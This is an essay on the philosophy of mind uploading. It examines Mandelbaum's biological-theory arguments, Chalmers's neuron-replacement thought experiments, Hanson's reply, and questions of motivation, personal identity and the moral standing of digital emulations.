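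Campero and colleagues draw a similar distinction when discussing critics who think neuroscience has focused too much on the firing of neurons and too little on everything else in the brain. Some of these critics may mean that the underlying chemistry is essential. But the same complaint could simply limit which algorithms would produce digital consciousness, without ruling it out. To cast doubt on the consciousness of every possible upload, Mandelbaum needs something like what Saad, in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, calls the biological requirement, which is roughly the claim that in our world nothing has experiences unless it has biological states. Saad argues that many views linking consciousness to biology are much weaker than this.

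Supporters of the requirement often compare the brain to the weather. Seth says that nothing gets wet in a weather-forecasting computer. Some people reply that a simulated person in a simulated storm would feel wet, but Seth objects that this assumes computation is enough for feeling, which is the point in dispute. The weather comparison doesn't settle this either, because simulating some things does produce them. For example, a computer that carries out every step of an addition has added. Block told Carroll that reasoning is arguably like addition in this respect, while consciousness may be more like rain, and that "we just don't know".

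### Replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known argument that consciousness doesn't depend on what a brain is made of is in David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience.) Chalmers argues that a system's functional organisation fully determines its experience. In the thought experiment, a woman looks at a ripe tomato while surgeons replace her neurons with silicon chips, one by one. Each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the old neuron did. By the end, her brain is entirely silicon and her behaviour hasn't changed.

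Suppose the silicon brain has no experience. Then her experience either vanished when the surgeons put in one particular chip or faded as they added more of them. It is hard to believe that one chip among billions could end her experience. But if her experience faded, at some stage the tomato looked only faintly coloured to her. Her brain was still working as it always had, so she would have kept insisting that the tomato was bright red. She would have been awake, attentive and rational, yet badly wrong about her own experience. Chalmers finds this very implausible and concludes that the silicon brain would be conscious.

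In a companion argument, a switch passes control back and forth between the woman's own brain and a silicon duplicate. If the two produced different experiences, her experience would change each time the switch was flipped, but she would never notice.

According to Seth, Block replies that the replacement argument begs the question, because anyone who thinks experience depends on neurons should expect it to change as the neurons are replaced. On this view, the woman need not notice, because experience can change without the person experiencing the change. This reply is consistent, but if experience can fade while everything a person says, remembers and decides stays the same, then it does much less in our mental lives than most people suppose. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a similar complaint in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, where he argues that theories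 of this kind must deny that consciousness plays an important cognitive role.

Other critics doubt that the chips could do what the neurons did. Seth cites the philosopher Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes through cell membranes. A silicon replacement would need to detect it, or a simulated version of it, in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also appear to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of harmful chemicals, so their signalling is tied to their metabolism. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith concludes from such points that the woman's behaviour would change as the surgeons worked, so the puzzle about unchanged behaviour would not arise. In a talk, Godfrey-Smith (2023) adds that even an artificial system that was a plausible candidate for a fly's kind of consciousness would need different hardware.

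Chalmers can accept much of this. His principle is that if a silicon brain had the same organisation as a biological brain, it would have the same experience. As the philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, this is compatible with neurons and similar cells being the only things that can have that organisation.

The neuron-replacement argument gives only limited support to the claim that an upload would be conscious. It doesn't apply to an upload based on wiring alone, because it assumes that every replacement part works perfectly. It also ends with a brain that has a chip for each neuron, whereas an upload would be a program running on shared processors, with no physical component corresponding to any particular neuron. The conclusion applies to uploads only if running the program gives the machine the same organisation as the brain, and supporters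 of integrated information theory would deny that it does.

Gidon and colleagues reversed Chalmers's thought experiment, which keeps the causal relations between neurons but removes the biology. They removed the causal relations and kept the neurons' activity. Their simulated brain had five cortical neurons, which all fired in response to green light. They recorded each neuron's voltage, then showed the green light again with a simulated amplifier set to force each neuron to follow its recording. The neurons were following it anyway, so the amplifier did nothing. But if the light had been red, the amplifier would have forced the neurons to respond as if it were green.

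Functionalists usually hold that a computation includes what a system would do with other inputs. If so, the amplifier changed the computation without changing anything that happened in the neurons. If computation produces experience, it seems that an idle amplifier could alter someone's experience. A functionalist can accept this, since what a system would do is a real fact about it, but the result is awkward. That awkwardness isn't evidence for the biological theory, because experience might depend on the actual physical activity, whether or not the active thing is alive.

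### The biological theory after 2022

The biological theory offered little beyond the claim that the brain's machinery matters when Mandelbaum called it underspecified, but Seth has since developed it. He argues that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and that life need not be based on carbon. On his account, the brain constantly predicts the state of the body to keep it alive, and emotions are part of how that regulation feels. Each neuron also works to keep itself going, so there is no clear line in the brain between staying alive and computing.

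This explains why a living body might shape people's experiences, especially emotions, but it may not show that life is necessary for having any experience at all. Seth describes his case as reasons for doubt and doesn't claim that a conscious artefact is impossible. Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

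Block returned to the subject in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, which appeared online in October 2025. He distinguishes a role, such as adding, from its realizer, the mechanism that performs it. An abacus and a calculator both add, but through different mechanisms. Block suggests that consciousness might require a particular kind of mechanism, and his main candidate is the brain's mixture of electrical and chemical signalling. Part of his evidence is evolutionary. Comb jellies, possibly the earliest branch of the animal family tree, have an almost entirely electrical nervous system, while every animal that seems plausibly conscious uses both kinds of signal. But chemical signalling may simply have allowed more flexible learning, which would explain the pattern without reference to consciousness.

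SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post on Block's article, asks which biological mechanism would be crucial to consciousness. Block considers inhibiting neurons as one job for chemical synapses, but concedes that electrical synapses can do it too. The post points out that whatever realizes a causal role plays another one at a lower level, so the dispute may be about which level matters.

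Block's comments to Carroll strengthen that suspicion. He said he is "not a substrate dependence person", and that neurons built from other materials might do just as well if their mechanisms were similar. This brings him close to subneural functionalism, the other half of Mandelbaum's dilemma. But a subneural functionalist can say that software need only compute what the small parts do, whereas Block thinks the physical process itself may have to occur, and this difference is decisive for uploads. He called a biological condition on consciousness "equally plausible" and said he had no really strong evidence for it.

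Gualtiero Piccinini is more pessimistic about uploading than Mandelbaum. In *The Myth of Mind Uploading* (2021), he argues that realistic simulations of human brains are implausible, as is the idea that they would have minds like ours, and that a person would not survive as a simulation.

### What experiments could settle

Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, ask which biological theories of consciousness anyone could test. They argue that no experiment could support the view, which some theorists may hold, that a machine could process information exactly as a brain does and still lack experience because it isn't biological. If surgeons replaced a part of a patient's brain that is crucial for consciousness with a chip that did the same work, the patient would give the same answers in every test. Experiments on consciousness ultimately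 depend on what people report. For example, researchers who stimulated a blind patient's brain with implanted electrodes know they produced simple visual experiences only because the patient described them.

Other theorists may hold that biology matters because living tissue can process information in ways that machines cannot. Klatzmann and Doerig think this view is testable, but that its supporters must identify a feature that is unique to biology and that consciousness depends on. They find no proposal that has done this. For example, experiments have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their branches, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't do the same. Klatzmann and Doerig also warn against assuming that every physical difference matters. A digital computer can capture how hurricanes form and move even though it can't follow the exact path of a chaotic weather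 system.

Their argument against the untestable version is persuasive as advice to scientists, but as they acknowledge, it doesn't show that the version is false. The argument also applies to functionalism. The patient with the chip would insist on being conscious whether Chalmers or Block was right, so the patient's word couldn't confirm functionalism. An upload's perfect behavior couldn't confirm it either.

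If biology matters because of what it can do, however, researchers should fail to build a functionally complete emulation on a computer in the first place. Seth describes new measures that might help to show whether this is so. They test whether a coarse description of a system, such as the activity of whole neurons, is enough to predict how that activity will change, or whether adding finer details improves the prediction. Engineers design computers so that the coarse description is enough. Researchers don't yet know whether it is enough for brains, but they can investigate this without first agreeing on a theory of consciousness.

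## Whether an upload would want anything, be useful, or be the same person

If the biological theory is true and uploads feel nothing, they might still be useful. Engineers could run thousands of copies of a good scientist and set them to work on the breakthroughs that would lead to superintelligence. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum argues that this plan might fail, because a mind without feelings might not want to do anything.

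### The argument from motivation

1. Extra minds help to solve a problem only if someone designed them to solve it or they are motivated to work on it.
2. Nobody would have designed the uploads for any particular problem. Part of the appeal of copying a brain is that nobody has to choose its goals.
3. So the uploads would have to be motivated.
4. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and some motivation has an unpleasant quality that pushes people to act.
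5. Uploads that felt nothing might therefore have no motivation, in which case they would do nothing on their own.

The uploads might lack beliefs too. On many theories, a state is a belief partly because it combines with desires to cause action, as Sydney's belief about the beer did when she walked to the fridge. On these theories, a creature without desires would have no beliefs, and so nothing to reason from. Mandelbaum concludes that such uploads would be "giant calculators" that people could neither control nor understand. People usually influence one another by appealing to each other's beliefs and desires. If that didn't work on uploads, their operators would have to learn how the software's smaller parts produce its behaviour, which advocates of emulation hoped would be unnecessary.

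Mandelbaum concedes in a footnote that something might be intelligent without believing or desiring anything. The calculators could therefore be very capable, and the difficulty would be getting them to work on the right problem.

### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson replied to the paper on Overcoming Bias before the journal had published it. He identifies three main claims and accepts two as true but long known. One is that uploads can't make anyone immortal if they aren't conscious, and that nobody knows much about which things are conscious. Hanson thinks the only evidence anyone has about consciousness is that people feel compelled to believe they are conscious at that moment. He says an upload would feel the same compulsion, and everyone else would remain unsure whether it was conscious. The other claim he accepts is that emulation gets harder as more of the detail inside neurons turns out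 to matter. He says every discussion he has seen in over thirty years accepted this.

Hanson rejects the third claim, that an unconscious emulation would be useless. By definition, he says, an emulation has the same input–output behaviour as the brain it came from. With artificial eyes and hands, it would seem to act just as the original person would have. An employer could select, train, instruct, reward and monitor it like any other worker. Mandelbaum might call its beliefs and motives fake, but employers, teachers and armies don't know whether their staff, students and soldiers have real ones either. Hanson sees no reason why fake motives would stop emulations from driving economic growth as human workers do.

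An unsigned comment under the post accuses Hanson of attacking a straw man. The commenter, who claims to be a former PhD student of Mandelbaum's, says Hanson ignores the overflow argument, which they take to be central. If that argument works, feelings depend on more than the connectome, so an upload built from the connectome alone would lack the attractions and aversions that motivate human workers, because these require the right feelings. It would also behave differently from the original, as in Mandelbaum's example of a sluggish copy of an energetic person. The commenter nevertheless thinks Mandelbaum's argument probably fails.

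### What each kind of copy would do

Hanson and the commenter are discussing different copies, and Mandelbaum's wording supports both readings. He asks what would follow if the biological theory were true only of felt experience and the connectome captured the rest of cognition, which suggests a copy that lacks only feeling. But he also says this copy might do nothing, in which case it would behave very differently from the original person.

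A wiring-only upload could well lack drive because it would leave out dopamine. A 2025 review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, reports that when researchers blocked people's dopamine receptors with drugs or reduced their dopamine release through diet, people reported less desire for more of a food or drug but liked it as much as before. The upload's lack of drive would come from the missing dopamine, whether or not the upload felt anything. Engineers who modelled dopamine's effects well enough could restore the drive, though modulators are hard to measure and model.

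A functionally complete emulation would start work whenever the original would have. Mandelbaum might reply that feelings help to cause behaviour, so software without them couldn't behave the same way. But he has already granted that a Turing machine could compute whatever neurons do, including which signals they send to the muscles. The commenter's version has a similar problem, because it defines attraction and aversion by what they dispose a creature to do. A functionally complete emulation would have those dispositions, so either it would have feelings or attraction and aversion don't require them.

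The biological theory therefore gives no further reason to think uploads would be useless. If they turned out to be useless, it would be because engineers had not copied enough of the brain's chemistry.

### Whether desire requires feeling

Mandelbaum's premise that desire involves feeling is also open to doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to want something is to be disposed to act to get it. If Nora wants tea, she is disposed to make herself some. She probably also enjoys the thought of tea, but on this theory her enjoyment is only a side effect. A functionally complete emulation of Nora would have the same disposition, so on this theory it would want tea too.

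The philosopher Galen Strawson defends the opposite view. He imagines creatures that can feel pleasure and displeasure but have no disposition to act, and says they would still seem to want whatever would please them. Strawson also thinks a state can't be about anything without consciousness. If so, an unconscious upload would lack beliefs whether or not it had desires. Mandelbaum doesn't go that far, and notes that philosophers commonly accept unconscious beliefs.

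Timothy Schroeder, who has written on desire and the neuroscience of reward, offers a third theory, that to want something is to use representations of it to drive a form of unconscious learning in which rewards strengthen whatever led to them. A creature that could neither move nor feel might then have desires, which many people will find outlandish, according to the encyclopedia. Schroeder bases his case partly on mild depression, in which, he suggests, pleasure fades more than desire does. *Three Faces of Desire*, a critical review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that he is discussing long-standing desires, whereas philosophers who tie desire to pleasure mainly mean momentary ones. It also points out that his theory has the odd implication that a hungry child who reaches for a roll wants it only as a means of keeping the child's body in balance.

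Mandelbaum's premise fits some desires better than others. A craving is hard to imagine without any feeling. But someone may want new skates for months while rarely thinking about them, and that desire can still explain why they notice a pair in a shop window.

The dopamine experiments show that wanting and pleasure can occur separately, but not that wanting can occur without any feeling, since the participants were conscious and described what they wanted. The review also treats such cases as departures from the normal pattern, often due to artificial interference with dopamine. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that addiction researchers recognise a kind of "wanting" that can be unconscious, but they put the word in quotation marks because they don't mean wanting in the everyday sense. Even pleasure may not always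 be conscious. *Pleasure and Desire*, a post on a philosophy blog, gives the example of reward signals that the gut sends to the brain in response to sugar and fat.

Mandelbaum says only that desire without feeling seems "much less clear" than belief without feeling. That is fair, but it isn't enough to support his conclusion about idle uploads. If desire requires feeling, a functionally complete emulation might have no desires in the strict sense, but it would still have states that led it to act exactly as the original's desires would have.

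### Beliefs that hurt

Mandelbaum calls his second argument about belief "even more exotic". People's beliefs matter to them. Evidence against a belief hurts, and people often respond by believing it more strongly. Some philosophers treat this as part of what a belief is, and Mandelbaum cites *The Science of Belief* (2021), which he wrote with Nicolas Porot. If they are right, a copy without valence (the positive or negative quality of mental states) could not have beliefs.

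This argument works better against wiring-only uploads than against functionally complete ones. Porot and Mandelbaum think science discovers what belief is by finding its causal role, much as chemists discovered what gold is. A functionally complete emulation would copy that role, so it would dismiss unwelcome evidence and hold its opinions as stubbornly as the original. The argument therefore succeeds against such an emulation only if the hurt has to be felt.

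Porot and Mandelbaum's later paper, *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical*, also makes it harder to treat hurt as essential to belief. They argue that people protect beliefs in this way only when the beliefs are central to their self-image. Someone who thinks the Amazon is the world's longest river will easily change their mind when shown evidence that the Nile is longer. They think this "cold" updating covers a great many beliefs, perhaps most. An upload with only cold beliefs might seem odd to other people, but it could still know plenty of science.

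### Goals that come from designers

Mandelbaum's argument allows that AI systems without feelings could still do things. In footnote 54 he considers the objection that cars and calculators do things without being motivated, and replies that they do so because motivated designers and users direct them to. He says that Nick Bostrom's imaginary paperclip maximiser, an AI that tries to turn everything into paperclips, must either be motivated to do this or have been given that function. Uploads are different because nobody would have chosen a function for them.

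Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe a system whose goals came from its designers. Researchers built a simulated town called Smallville, where each agent combined a language model with a written memory and life story. One agent's story included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that on most theories of desire, it wanted the party to happen. Mandelbaum could reply that only the researchers wanted anything, but the agent organised a party in either case. The AI systems that METR tests likewise complete long software tasks, although nobody has shown that they feel any wish to.

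The footnote suggests a remedy for an idle upload, which is to give it a goal. For the Smallville agent, that meant adding a sentence to a file. Nobody knows how to write a goal into a copy of a brain, and learning how could take a lot of neuroscience. Mandelbaum's worry about wiring-only uploads therefore remains, though a functionally complete emulation might take on a goal if someone asked it to.

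### Whether the upload would be the same person

An upload could do the original person's job without being the same person. Mandelbaum suggests that a person's character may involve the kind of feelings they have. People think of themselves as very energetic, or as very calm and patient, and a connectome leaves such traits out. He asks whether a copy could be you if it was a "sickly sloth" while you were full of energy and ideas. He doesn't commit to a theory of personal identity, and he accepts that personalities can change over a lifetime.

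People seem to survive changes of this kind. Depression or an underactive thyroid can make an energetic person listless for years, but their family doesn't conclude that they have died. The person may still care about the same things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a parent who is tired or low may be less disposed to act for a child's benefit without wanting the child's welfare any less. A sluggish copy might likewise share the original's aims.

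A copy that had become cruel would be a better example for Mandelbaum. He cites a 2014 study by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, who found that people consider moral traits more essential to identity than any other part of the mind. Hormones and neuromodulators affect aggression, so an upload without them might differ from the original in a trait that people consider more important to identity than energy.

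An upload also differs from someone with depression, who still has the same living brain. If scanning destroys the brain, the upload can be the same person only through psychological continuity, so missing traits matter more.

Even a perfect psychological match might not make an upload the same person. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. He then imagines a scan that leaves a man called Dave unharmed and produces a digital copy, DigiDave. We would naturally say that the biological man is still Dave and DigiDave is someone else. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the original brain survives, it is hard to see why destroying that brain would turn DigiDave into Dave.

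Chalmers also gives an argument for survival. In his example, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with equivalent silicon circuits every month for 100 months. No single operation seems to kill him, so he appears to survive them all. The surgeons could then shorten the process to hours or minutes, and eventually replace everything at once. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate before undergoing the sudden, destructive kind.

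Philosophers disagree about similar cases. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Of these, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Jonah Goldwater rejects Chalmers's defence of uploading and argues that a mind can be uploaded only if it is an abstract object, in which case a person could have many instances, as a book has many copies. The leading theories of personal identity instead treat a mind as one particular thing.

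These problems would arise even if the upload had all the original's energy and charm. *Replication Ethics* (2017) likewise points out that even a conscious emulation of someone's brain need not be that person. Mandelbaum's sloth example therefore adds fairly little to the case against immortality, and better modelling of the brain's chemistry might solve the problem it raises. The biological theory is a much greater threat to the prospect of immortality. Chalmers agrees that if all that remained of him was an upload without consciousness, he would arguably not exist.

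### The moral standing of digital people

Mandelbaum doesn't discuss how people should treat uploads, so any moral implications of his view have to be inferred. If the biological theory is true, uploads can't suffer. Anyone who thinks only conscious beings have moral standing should then conclude that deleting an upload doesn't wrong it, even if it begs for its life as the original would have.

Many philosophers reject that condition. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several who think that AI systems could have wellbeing or moral standing without consciousness, in some cases because the systems have complex preferences and goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a system's life can go well or badly without consciousness, partly because on some theories wellbeing depends on whether desires are satisfied. But if Mandelbaum is right that desire requires feeling, an unconscious upload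 has no desires to satisfy. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) describes both the view that a state needs only the right function to be a desire and the view that it must also be felt. Which view is correct makes little difference to how useful an upload is to an employer, but it could determine whether the employer owes the upload anything.

Subneural functionalism implies almost the opposite. On that view, an upload with enough of the right detail could be conscious, and an early version with badly modelled chemistry might be conscious and miserable. Mandelbaum leaves both possibilities open, which is a reason to be careful with uploads rather than treat them as mere tools.

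In *Sims and Vulnerability*, the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski writes that conscious emulations would need protection from whoever controlled their hardware, who could erase, alter or secretly copy them. They would have adult minds but be as dependent as small children, perhaps for their whole existence. Chomanski thinks protecting them depends more on well-designed institutions than on individual ethics, and he prefers several competing institutions to a single central authority.

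### How philosophers have responded

Chomanski's article is also one of the few published discussions of Mandelbaum's paper. He credits Mandelbaum with "powerful arguments" but gives them only a paragraph and declines to judge who is right. He merges the two halves of Mandelbaum's dilemma when he says that emulations would need much finer detail if consciousness depends on the brain's specific hardware. On the biological theory, adding detail to the software wouldn't be enough.

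Mandelbaum's paper has attracted little attention. PhilArchive's list of works citing Sandberg's 2013 paper on feasibility shows seven citations for it, though that count may be out of date. Hanson's blog post appears to be the only sustained reply.
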